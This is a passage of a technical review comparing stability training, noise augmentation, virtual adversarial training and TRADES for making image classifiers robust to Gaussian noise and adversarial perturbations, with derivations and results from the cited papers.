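Noise augmentation is simpler because the network trains on noisy copies with their correct labels. Zheng and colleagues tried it on a ranking task in which the network decides which of two pictures is more similar to a third. The score is the number of correct decisions minus the number of wrong ones, counting only cases where at least one of the two pictures is among the 30 closest results. The score fell from 7,312 without noise augmentation to 6,300 with it at σ = 0.1 and 5,065 at σ = 0.2, which is 31% below the score without it. They describe this as underfitting, meaning the network no longer learned the original task well.

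Strong noise can hide the details that separate two similar classes, but noise augmentation still trains the network to give the true label a probability of 1 on the noisy copy. Stability training instead uses the network's output on the clean picture as the target, including any uncertainty in that output, and a small weight α further reduces the noisy copy's influence. If the network gives the true label a probability close to 1 on the clean picture, the clean output is almost identical to the label, and only α distinguishes the stability term from a label loss on the noisy copy. In *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jeong and Shin (2020) make the related point that the stability loss requires the network to fit the label on the clean picture and the noisy copy at the same time.

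The ranking scores come from one task and two fairly strong noise levels. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) reports a broader comparison of two ways to train ResNet-18 with the same Gaussian noise. One uses a label loss on the noisy copies, and the other uses a label loss on the clean pictures plus a consistency loss. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures, then average accuracy under other kinds of noise, such as impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values.

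| Dataset | Ordinary training | Noise augmentation | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% / 60.3% | 91.6% / 89.9% | 93.6% / 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% / 30.6% | 67.8% / 65.5% | 72.8% / 68.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 59.1% / 24.5% | 51.3% / 37.3% | 56.0% / 39.5% |

On CIFAR-100, noise augmentation lowers clean accuracy by 8 points, while the consistency loss lowers it by 3 and gives better accuracy under noise. The gaps in clean accuracy are far larger than the variation between runs. But the consistency loss may not account for all of this advantage, because that version also trains on the clean pictures and their labels. A fairer comparison would be noise augmentation that mixes clean and noisy pictures. Laermann and colleagues tried this and found that it protected clean accuracy to some extent but lowered accuracy under noise.

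### The "KL divergence" is a cross-entropy

Zheng and colleagues call their distance for classifiers the KL divergence, but the formula they give is

−Σₖ pₖ(x) ln pₖ(x′)

This is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean output:

−Σₖ pₖ(x) ln pₖ(x′) = KL(p(x)‖p(x′)) + H(p(x)), where H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy measures how undecided an output is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. For the cat picture, with outputs of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the sum is

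0.887 = 0.085 + 0.802

About 90% of the "distance" is therefore unrelated to the noise. If the noise had no effect, the KL divergence would be zero, but the cross-entropy would still be 0.802, and the network could reduce it only by becoming more confident.

This affects training only if the gradient passes through the clean output. A program can prevent that by holding the clean output fixed when computing the gradient, which is called stopping the gradient (the "detach" function in PyTorch). The entropy is then a constant, and both formulas train the network in exactly the same way. If the gradient does pass through the clean output, the two formulas can push that output in opposite directions. The table shows how one gradient step on the stability term would change the raw scores for "cat", "dog" and "aeroplane" in this example, if the step changed the scores directly with a learning rate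 of 1.

| Stability term | Change in clean scores | Change in noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | −0.18, +0.10, +0.08 | +0.20, −0.10, −0.10 |
| Cross-entropy | +0.14, −0.06, −0.07 | +0.20, −0.10, −0.10 |
| Either one, clean output fixed | 0, 0, 0 | +0.20, −0.10, −0.10 |

All three versions pull the noisy output towards the clean one. The KL divergence also pulls the clean output towards the noisy one, which lowers the network's confidence that the clean picture shows a cat, whereas the cross-entropy raises that confidence. This is harmless if the picture does show a cat. If it shows a dog, the label loss lowers the "cat" score by 0.70, while the cross-entropy term raises it by 0.14 times α. With α = 0.01 the conflict is negligible, but with α = 10 the stability term would outweigh the label loss and reinforce the mistake.

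Both versions are in use. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) has the same formula as Zheng and colleagues and correctly calls it a cross-entropy. Laermann and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues, and Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis all use the KL divergence. The formula printed by Laermann and colleagues has a stray minus sign, so training with it as printed would reward instability. A quick test of a KL implementation is to check that it returns zero for two identical outputs and a positive number for two different ones.

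Holding the clean output fixed is a sensible default because it removes the ambiguity. *Augmentation-induced Consistency Regularization for Classification* (2022) warns that a consistency loss can collapse to a useless solution without this step, but its argument covers the consistency loss by itself. Zheng and colleagues don't mention stopping the gradient through the clean output, and their networks trained normally, with the label loss to prevent a collapse.

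### What the original experiments found

Zheng and colleagues first tested whether their embeddings could detect near-duplicates. They paired 650,000 web images with distorted copies and collected 900,000 pairs of different images, each pair taken from the results of a single search. They classified two images as near-duplicates if the distance between their embeddings was below a threshold. Stability training raised recall, the share of true near-duplicates detected, by 3 percentage points for JPEG copies when 98% of detections were correct. For thumbnails, recall rose by 1 percentage point when 99.5% were correct. With σ = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the share of JPEG copies within an embedding distance of 0.1 of their originals rose from 76% to 86%.

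Stability training raised the ranking score slightly, from 7,312 to 7,368 on the original pictures, from 7,286 to 7,360 on JPEG copies, from 7,298 to 7,322 on crops and from 7,160 to 7,172 on thumbnails. Zheng and colleagues write that the stabilised network scored higher on distorted pictures than the baseline did on the originals. This is true for JPEG copies and crops but not for thumbnails. They don't report variation between runs, so the 12-point gain on thumbnails could be due to chance.

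For classification, they trained an Inception network, a leading image classifier of the time, on ImageNet and tested it on JPEG copies at two quality levels. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network ranks the true label first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the true label is among its top five.

| Measure and training | Original | JPEG quality 50 | JPEG quality 10 |
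|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1, ordinary | 77.8% | 75.1% | 61.1% |
| Top-1, stability | 77.9% | 75.7% | 67.9% |
| Top-5, ordinary | 93.9% | 92.4% | 83.0% |
| Top-5, stability | 93.6% | 92.7% | 88.3% |

Heavy compression lowers the ordinary network's top-1 accuracy by 16.7 points and the stabilised network's by 10.0. Accuracy on the original pictures stays within the stated statistical error of 0.3 points. This is good evidence that training with Gaussian noise can protect a network against a different kind of damage. It doesn't show that the consistency loss is responsible, because the ImageNet experiment has no comparison with noise augmentation.

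*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) provides an independent test with real cameras. The researchers photographed the same objects with a Samsung phone and an iPhone, fine-tuned MobileNetV2, a small network, on the Samsung photos, and measured how often its outputs diverged between the two phones. With the KL divergence as the distance, Gaussian noise reduced this instability from 6.62% to 4.82%. With the ℓ2 distance between embeddings, it fell from 7.22% to 5.12%. Simulated changes in colour, brightness and compression did about as well as Gaussian noise.

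Using the matching iPhone photo as the perturbed copy gave the lowest instability, 3.91%, but only with the embedding distance. With the KL divergence, instability was 6.32%, hardly better than with ordinary fine-tuning. Ten iPhone photos per class were enough to reach 4.22% with the embedding distance. The two baselines differ by 0.6 points, so differences of a few tenths of a point between the methods mean little. But a developer who knows which two devices matter, and can photograph the same objects with both, can probably do better than Gaussian noise.

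### Choosing the noise level and the weight

Zheng and colleagues searched values of σ from 0.01 to 0.4 and of α from 0.001 to 1. Laermann and colleagues searched values up to 1 for σ and 10 for α. The table lists settings that worked in particular experiments.

| Experiment | Distance | σ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates (Zheng and colleagues) | ℓ2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet (Zheng and colleagues) | Cross-entropy | 0.04 | 0.01 |
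| Phone photos | ℓ2 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Phone photos | KL | 0.16 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis) | KL | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis) | KL | 0 to 0.6 | 0.2 |

The two distances in the phone experiment needed values of α that differed by a factor of 1,000, so a value tuned for one distance doesn't help in choosing a value for another.

For weak noise, σ and α do much the same job. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis show that the average KL divergence is then approximately

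(σ²/2) · Σₖ pₖ(x) · ‖∇ₓ ln pₖ(x)‖²

The sum measures how quickly the log-probabilities change as the picture changes, with more weight on the more likely classes. When the noise is weak, doubling σ has about the same effect as multiplying α by four, so a user can fix one and tune the other. With stronger noise, the approximation becomes inaccurate and both need tuning.

Their own method draws a new σ for each picture, between 0 and a maximum, to keep the network from adapting to one noise level and failing at others. With a maximum of 0.2, the average σ² is the same as for a fixed σ of 0.115, so the weak-noise formula gives the same penalty for both. Any advantage over that fixed σ has to come from the stronger draws and the variety. In their tests of noise augmentation on CIFAR-10, accuracy under noise was 85.2% with a fixed σ of 0.1 and 89.9% with the variable σ. The variable version also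 trained on stronger noise, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of variety.

They also varied α on CIFAR-100, here with a maximum σ of 0.2 and one noisy copy per picture:

| α | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 74.4% | 62.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | 74.2% | 67.1% |
| 0.2 | 73.3% | 67.7% |
| 0.3 | 73.0% | 67.9% |

Setting α to 0.1 gives most of the benefit. Raising it to 0.3 adds 0.8 points under noise but loses 1.2 points on clean pictures. At α = 0.3, using three noisy copies instead of one adds another 0.6 points under noise, a small gain for the extra computation.

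If α is far too large, the network can minimize the stability term by giving every picture the same output, with or without noise. *Representation Learning via Consistent Assignment of Views to Clusters* (2021) describes this failure in a method that groups pictures without labels. With the consistency loss alone, all the pictures end up in one group or a handful, so the method adds a term that spreads them evenly across groups. In stability training, the label loss has to prevent the collapse. With the KL divergence on CIFAR-10, the symptoms would be a stability term near zero, a label loss stuck near ln 10 (2.30) and 10% accuracy.

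Starting from a trained network reduces this risk. Laermann and colleagues did this and kept the weights that performed best on clean validation images, so they would not have kept weights from a run that had started to collapse. This may partly explain why they could use an α as high as 10.

### Variants of the distance

The KL divergence takes one output as the reference, which suits noise, where one picture is clearly the original. But a photograph rotated by 20 degrees is not a damaged copy of the upright one, and either could have been the original. For such changes, Laermann and colleagues average the two orders:

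½ · KL(p(x)‖p(x′)) + ½ · KL(p(x′)‖p(x))

For the cat picture, this gives 0.089 instead of 0.085. In the experiments with rotated training pictures, the symmetric version was more accurate than the one-way version at every test rotation above zero, but less accurate on upright pictures. With its worst settings, the symmetric version was also less accurate on upright pictures than ordinary training, but the one-way version was not. Anyone who uses the symmetric version should therefore watch clean accuracy more closely.

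Another symmetric option, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each output with the average of all the outputs. When Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis used it in place of the KL divergence, accuracy under noise fell from 90.9% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.4% to 66.1% on CIFAR-100. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two similar outputs is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so the same α gives a weaker penalty, and a larger α may close part of the gap.

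Jeong and Shin draw at least two noisy copies of each picture and compare the output for each copy with the average of those outputs, rather than with the output for the clean picture. They also apply the label loss to the noisy copies, so neither loss uses the clean picture. This suits their purpose, because their classifier will also receive noisy copies when in use, but it gives up the protection against underfitting that led Zheng and colleagues to keep the label loss on clean pictures.

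### Searching for the worst direction without labels

Virtual adversarial training keeps the consistency loss but replaces the random noise with a search for the perturbation that changes the network's output most. It uses the clean output as a "virtual" label in place of the true one, so it also works on unlabelled pictures. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, a year before stability training.

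The later version, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) describe in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, has these steps:

1. Compute the clean output and hold it fixed.
2. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
3. Move the picture a tiny distance along d (one millionth in their experiments), and compute the gradient of the KL divergence between the clean output and the new one.
4. Rescale this gradient to length ε and use it as the perturbation δ.
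5. Add KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ)) to the label loss on the clean picture.

The tiny move in step 3 avoids the zero gradient at the clean picture, as the noisy start does in TRADES. Steps 3 and 4 turn the random direction towards the one the output is most sensitive to. Repeating these steps should bring it closer, but one round was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Training takes at most about three times as long as ordinary training.

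The loss has the same form as that of TRADES, which came later and uses a longer search, but Miyato and colleagues mainly wanted better accuracy on clean pictures, especially when few of them have labels. In some experiments they also added the entropy of the clean output to the loss, to make the network's predictions more confident. This reduced the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 14.18% to 13.15%. The KL divergence plus this entropy is almost the same as the formula that Zheng and colleagues called the KL divergence.

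Miyato and colleagues also ran their method with a random perturbation of length ε in place of the search. This version is very close to stability training with the KL divergence and a fixed clean output, so the comparison shows how much the search adds. The table gives error rates on clean test pictures, including those of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Task | No perturbation | Random perturbation | Searched perturbation |
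|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 100 labels | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

With all the labels, random perturbations achieve about half the improvement that searched ones do. With only 100 labels on MNIST, the error with random perturbations is five times as high as with searched ones.

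The direction of the perturbation matters in its own right, apart from any effect it has on how erratic training is. Random perturbations may make training erratic because each draw pushes the weights in a different direction. On MNIST, the gradient of the consistency loss varied up to three times as much with random perturbations as with searched ones. Miyato and colleagues brought the variation down to a similar level by averaging the gradient over nine random perturbations per update, and gave the random version its best value of α, but it still did worse. For small perturbations, the random version penalises the sensitivity of the output summed over all directions, while the search penalises only the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction.

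## Why a worst-case search and random noise teach different things

The easiest way to compare TRADES with stability training is to keep the loss fixed and change only the perturbation. Carmon and colleagues set out the two methods in this way. Both minimise

CE(p(x), y) + β · R(x)

but they use different penalties R(x):

- **Worst-case search:** the maximum of KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ)) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
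- **Random noise:** the average of KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ)) over Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ

TRADES computes its penalty with a worst-case search, while stability training uses random noise. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for TRADES and a noise level of 0.25 for stability training. They tested the TRADES model against PGD attacks, but used the stability-trained model in a classifier that votes over noisy copies of an input to guarantee robustness. Their results therefore don't show which penalty is better for the same task.

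### Two losses and two kinds of perturbation

The choice of perturbation is independent of the choice between a label loss and a consistency loss. Most of the methods described so far fit into a table with a column for each kind of perturbation and a row for each loss, plus a row for methods that apply both losses to the perturbed picture.

| Loss on the perturbed picture | Worst-case search | Random noise |
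|---|---|---|
| Label loss | FGSM and PGD training | Noise augmentation |
| Consistency loss | TRADES, virtual adversarial training | Stability training |
| Both | ALP, MART | Jeong and Shin's method |

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also tested the two main worst-case methods under noise. On CIFAR-10, PGD training reached 79.3% accuracy and TRADES 77.8%, compared with about 90% for noise augmentation and 91% for the consistency loss. Changing the perturbation made a difference of more than 10 points, much more than the 1.0 to 1.5 points from changing the loss, although a test on noisy pictures naturally favours networks trained on noise.

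### A short attack can do more than long noise

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so Gaussian noise added to it has an ℓ2 length close to σ√3072, or 13.9 when σ = 0.25. An ℓ∞ perturbation with a budget of 8/255 is longest when it changes every value by the full budget, and its length is then only 1.74, about an eighth of the noise's.

Although the noise is larger, the worst perturbation can change the score much more. Suppose the network's score is linear, s = w · x, with weights w of Euclidean length ‖w‖. As in the two-pixel example, the worst perturbation lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights all have the same absolute value, this comes to 1.74‖w‖. The noise raises or lowers the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of only 0.25‖w‖.

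Worst-case search and random noise teach different things because their perturbations align differently with the gradient of the score. For a linear score, the gradient is the weight vector w, and a perturbation shifts the score by ‖w‖ times the perturbation's length times the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and w.

| Perturbation | Length | Size of cosine | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
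| Worst ℓ∞ perturbation, ε = 8/255 | 1.74 | 1 | 1.74‖w‖ |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25 | 13.9 | about 0.018 | about 0.25‖w‖ |

Gaussian noise spreads its squared length roughly evenly over 3,072 perpendicular directions, and the gradient is only one of them. The attack puts all its length into that direction. A random draw would have to fall seven standard deviations below the average to lower the score as much as the attack does, which happens about twice in a trillion draws.

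The attack's advantage depends on how widely the weights are spread. If the score depends on a single pixel value, the attack shifts it by 0.03‖w‖ and the noise still shifts it by about 0.25‖w‖. The two shifts are equal when the weights are spread evenly over about 64 pixel values.

### Which patterns a network can keep using

Two simple patterns illustrate what this means for training. In the first, every pixel value is 0.02 above a threshold for one class and 0.02 below it for the other. A network can detect this pattern by averaging all 3,072 values. Noise with σ = 0.25 typically changes the average by about 0.0045, so it reverses the answer about five times in a million. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can move the average by 0.031 and reverse the answer every time.

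The second pattern is a single pixel value that is 0.2 above the threshold for one class and 0.2 below it for the other. The same noise reverses the answer 21% of the time, but the attacker can't move the value far enough to reverse it.

Training on noise therefore encourages a network to average over many pixel values, even if each one carries very little information. Training on ℓ∞ attacks instead encourages it to ignore faint, widespread patterns and rely on strong contrasts, even those that cover only a small area. Real networks combine patterns in more complicated ways, but the example shows that neither kind of training teaches everything the other does.

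### What the two penalties measure when perturbations are small

For a network that isn't linear, a second-order approximation of the KL divergence gives a similar comparison. The derivation has three steps:

1. In the formula for KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ)), expand ln pₖ(x + δ) to second order in δ.
2. The first-order part is −δ · Σₖ pₖ∇ln pₖ. Each term pₖ∇ln pₖ equals ∇pₖ, and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero and this part vanishes.
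3. The second-order part contains Σₖ pₖ∇²ln pₖ. For the same reason, this sum equals −G, where G = Σₖ pₖ(∇ln pₖ)(∇ln pₖ)ᵀ.

The result is

KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

The matrix G is the Fisher information of the output with respect to the input. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of pictures, and each eigenvalue measures how sensitive the output is to changes along one of them. Let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue.

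Gaussian noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, so its average penalty adds up all the eigenvalues. Their sum is the trace of G, which equals the sum in the weak-noise formula for stability training. An ℓ2 search puts its whole length ε into the most sensitive direction, as *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) explains. The penalties are therefore

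random noise: (σ²/2) · trace(G)

ℓ2 search: (ε²/2) · λ₁

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the approximation in full. But its formula for Gaussian noise uses the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace, so the noise penalty given there needs to be corrected.

G has rank at most K − 1 because it is made from K gradients, one for each class, and their weighted sum is zero. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) also proves this bound. For CIFAR-10, at most 9 of G's 3,072 eigenvalues are above zero, so the trace is between one and nine times λ₁. The two penalties would differ much more if G had thousands of large eigenvalues.

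The ratio is often near the lower end. For example, if three classes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the gradients of their raw scores are perpendicular and of length 1, the eigenvalues above zero are 0.334 and 0.126, so the trace is only 1.38 times λ₁. If nearly all the probability lies on two classes, the ratio is usually close to 1. Noise and an ℓ2 search therefore give similar penalties when σ equals ε and both are small, and adjusting β can remove much of the remaining difference.

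The low rank also helps explain why virtual adversarial training needs only one round of its search. The method takes a tiny step along a random direction d and computes a gradient there, which is approximately proportional to Gd. Multiplying by G removes every part of d outside the few sensitive directions, of which there are at most 9 for CIFAR-10. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) avoids the repeated search by finding the most sensitive direction from a matrix with one row and column per class, 10 by 10 for CIFAR-10, instead of from the 3,072 by 3,072 matrix G.

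### The same approximation for a label loss

With a label loss L, the first-order part no longer vanishes. Let H be the Hessian of L, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the picture. The table shows the leading penalty each combination adds to the clean loss.

| Loss | ℓ2 search | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Label loss | ε · ‖∇L‖ | (σ²/2) · trace(H) |
| Consistency loss | (ε²/2) · λ₁ | (σ²/2) · trace(G) |

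An attacker can move the input in the direction that increases the label loss fastest, so for a small perturbation budget ε, the added loss is proportional to ε. Random noise is as likely to move the input down the slope as up it, so on average the slope's effect cancels out, leaving only the effect of curvature, which is proportional to ε².

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis state that H and G are identical for cross-entropy, but this is true only if the raw scores are linear in the picture near the point in question. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) points out that networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, meet this condition almost everywhere. With smooth activations, H has an extra term for the curvature of the scores.

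For a ReLU network and very weak noise, noise augmentation therefore has the same penalty as stability training with the KL divergence and α = 1. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis used α = 0.3 on CIFAR-100, where their method's clean accuracy was five points higher than that of noise augmentation. Part of that advantage may come from the weaker penalty. Running noise augmentation with a similarly low weight on the noisy copies would test this.

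### Curvature and its limits as a measure of robustness

A newer analysis, *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection* (Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues, 2024), also covers label losses. It shows that training with Gaussian noise reduces the eigenvalues of H, and proves a converse, that lower curvature makes the network's internal features more stable under noise. Nguyen and colleagues believe they are the first to link noise training, curvature and robustness formally, but Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis derived a similar link for the consistency loss in 2021.

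Nguyen and colleagues also argue that stability training is too strict because it matches every noisy copy to its own clean picture. Their method aligns the cluster of noisy pictures in a class with the cluster of clean ones, which constrains individual pictures less.

The 2021 paper supports its theory with measurements on CIFAR-10, where its noise-trained network had smaller gradients and lower curvature than an ordinary one. The paper's probability bound for changes in the output gives no practical guarantee, however. The bound contains a factor of 2 to the power of the number of pixel values, or about 10⁹²⁵ for CIFAR-10, so it falls below 1 only for changes thousands of times larger than noise typically causes.

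Low sensitivity at the clean picture doesn't guarantee that the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, is far away. For example, if a two-class linear classifier has weights of length 1 and gives a picture a score of 2, the boundary is at distance 2 and λ₁ is 0.105. Multiplying all the weights by 5 leaves the boundary in place but raises the score to 10 and lowers λ₁ to about 0.001, because the classifier is now almost certain.

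Zhang and colleagues propose λ₁ as a measure of robustness in their Fisher information paper, but their results show that it can disagree with the outcome of an attack. For ResNet-18, the average λ₁ was 1.11 on ImageNet and 5.95 on a set of medical images, and the lower value suggests that the ImageNet network is more robust. But the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard search for small perturbations, succeeded on 95% of the ImageNet pictures and 37% of the medical ones. The paper recommends using λ₁ alongside attacks, and these figures are a good reason not to use it alone.

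### Realistic noise is too strong for the approximation

The similarity between noise and an ℓ2 search holds only for small perturbations. To match the penalty of a search with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, σ would have to be between 0.17 and 0.5, depending on the ratio of the trace to λ₁. Noise that strong has an ℓ2 length of 9 to 28, and its standard deviation is roughly that of the pixel values in ordinary pictures, about 0.25. Derivatives at the clean picture give little information about the network's output that far away.

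The mismatch is worse for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If the most sensitive direction is spread evenly over the pixel values, σ would have to be between 0.58 and 1.74 to give a penalty of the same size, with pixel values from 0 to 1. No usable noise level is that high.

The approximation may be poor even at smaller distances. For perturbations of up to 8/255, Zhang and colleagues measured an error of 0.00068 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They call this negligible because it is tiny compared with λ₁, which averaged 0.77. It is more relevant to compare the error with the approximation's estimate, ½δᵀGδ. If each pixel value moved up or down by 8/255 at random, this estimate would average between 0.0004 and 0.0034, so the error could be a fifth of the estimate or larger than the estimate itself.

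### Flat boundaries and random directions

Two other results apply to strong noise as well. They assume a decision boundary that is nearly flat on the scale of the noise, instead of assuming small perturbations.

Fawzi and colleagues start with r, the shortest distance from a picture to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the distance in a random direction is typically about √d · r, where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. They also consider an attacker who can search only a random m-dimensional subspace, made up of combinations of m random patterns. The shortest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) · r. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as r, which may still be hard to see.

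As a demonstration, they searched for a perturbation made only of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different sizes and positions. The perturbation they found was invisible in the photograph but changed its label to "pineapple". The word patterns were not random, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

For curved boundaries, the theorem shows that the √(d/m) rule holds to within a modest factor if m is large and the curvature multiplied by r is less than about 0.2 · m/d. Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks, using 1,000 pictures for each and subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions. The measured distance was on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one.

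The evidence for purely random noise (m = 1) is weaker. The theorem then requires an extremely flat boundary, its constants become loose, and the measured averages don't extend to m = 1. Fawzi and colleagues estimated the curvature from two-dimensional slices and found it low enough for the theorem to apply to subspaces with about a thousandth of the input dimensions, which is still more than a hundred dimensions for an ImageNet picture.

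### From an error rate to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same geometry to turn an error rate into a distance. If the boundary is flat and the network mislabels a share μ of noisy copies of a picture, the nearest error is at distance

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. The noisy copies themselves are about 5.54 from a CIFAR-10 picture, more than 20 times as far. A small error rate in noise is therefore enough to imply an adversarial example very close by.

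Applied to σ = 0.25, the formula shows how hard it is to move the boundary away by reducing errors in noise.

| Error rate on noisy copies | Distance to nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.58 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 |
| 1 in a million | 1.19 |
| 2 in a trillion | 1.74 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 1 in a million only doubles the distance. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes through the data, adding fresh noise each time, so training used 200 noisy copies of each picture. An error that occurs once in a million draws would hardly ever appear among those copies, but a worst-case search looks for such errors directly.

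Networks also have much higher error rates than this on new pictures. A network that Ford and colleagues trained at σ = 0.25 labelled 99.4% of noisy training pictures correctly, but only 62.2% of noisy test pictures. For a picture with an error rate of 37.8%, the formula gives a distance of 0.08.

The formula also explains how the aeroplane picture that Sutton and colleagues attacked can have both a low error rate in noise and an adversarial example nearby. Random perturbations ten times as long as their attack changed the picture's label in 0.2% of draws. If the boundary is flat, that error rate implies that the nearest error is about half the attack's length away. This is plausible because they moved the picture along a single gradient and didn't look for the shortest route.

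### How well the formula fits real networks

To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that gave each test picture an error rate of 1%, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so the test doesn't cover errors further away.

The prediction can be far off for an individual image. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts an error at distance 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. An estimate based on one wrong label can therefore be much larger than the distance to the nearest error.

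Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the boundary. For any classifier with an error rate μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit. The theorem only bounds the distance from the noisy copies, so the clean picture could in principle be far from every error even when its noisy copies are close to one.

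On CIFAR-10, both kinds of training raised the noise level that the network could withstand and increased the distance to the nearest error. Noise augmentation had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. The adversarially trained network also departed furthest from the flat-boundary prediction, with errors further away than its performance in noise would suggest.

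On handwritten digits, however, robustness to a worst-case search did not protect against random noise outside the search's budget. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resists small ℓ∞ perturbations largely by applying a threshold to the pixel values. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, it labelled 78.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With pepper noise corrupting random pixels at a rate of 20%, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. A threshold that removes changes within the budget can amplify larger ones.

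## Results on random noise and damaged images

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the clean image, which should also reduce errors under random noise. Researchers disagree about whether it protects against noise as well as training on noise does. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects better. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis report that training with Gaussian noise and a consistency loss works much better than adversarial training. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group measured robustness and how strong its training noise was.

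### How to test

A test at a single noise level favours whichever network was trained near that level, so it is better to measure accuracy at several levels, including some well above the training level. It is also better to report the noise's actual standard deviation, because programs often clip noisy pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 or limit the noise itself to a maximum size. Both make the noise weaker than the nominal σ.

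Zhang and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of each picture, which is plenty for an average over 10,000 test pictures but too few to judge whether one picture meets a strict tolerance. A picture with a true probabilistic robustness of 98% has a 40% chance of producing at most one error in 100 copies, which would let it pass as 99% robust.

For damaged pictures, the usual tests are ImageNet-C and its smaller relatives CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C. A common score is the plain average

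(1 / MJ) · Σₘ Σⱼ Aₘⱼ

where Aₘⱼ is the accuracy on corruption type m at severity j, M is the number of types and J the number of severity levels. Any corruption used in training should stay out of this average. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis leave out Gaussian noise for this reason. Scores for each type should accompany the average, because a large gain on noise can hide a loss on fog. It also helps to tune σ and α on different corruptions from those in the final test, since otherwise the "unseen" damage has influenced the training after all.

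### Stability training against data augmentation

Data augmentation, which includes noise augmentation, means training on altered copies of pictures with their original labels. Laermann and colleagues compared it with stability training on 200 ImageNet classes, with 450 training pictures per class. Every run started from the same ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and continued for 10 passes through the data. They tried three values of α for stability training, and altered either every picture or a random half of them for augmentation. They used four levels of Gaussian noise, about 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 1, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

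For each method, they then reported the networks that did best and worst on the test pictures at the strength they considered realistic. This shows how much the settings matter, but choosing the best networks on the test pictures makes both methods' best results somewhat optimistic.

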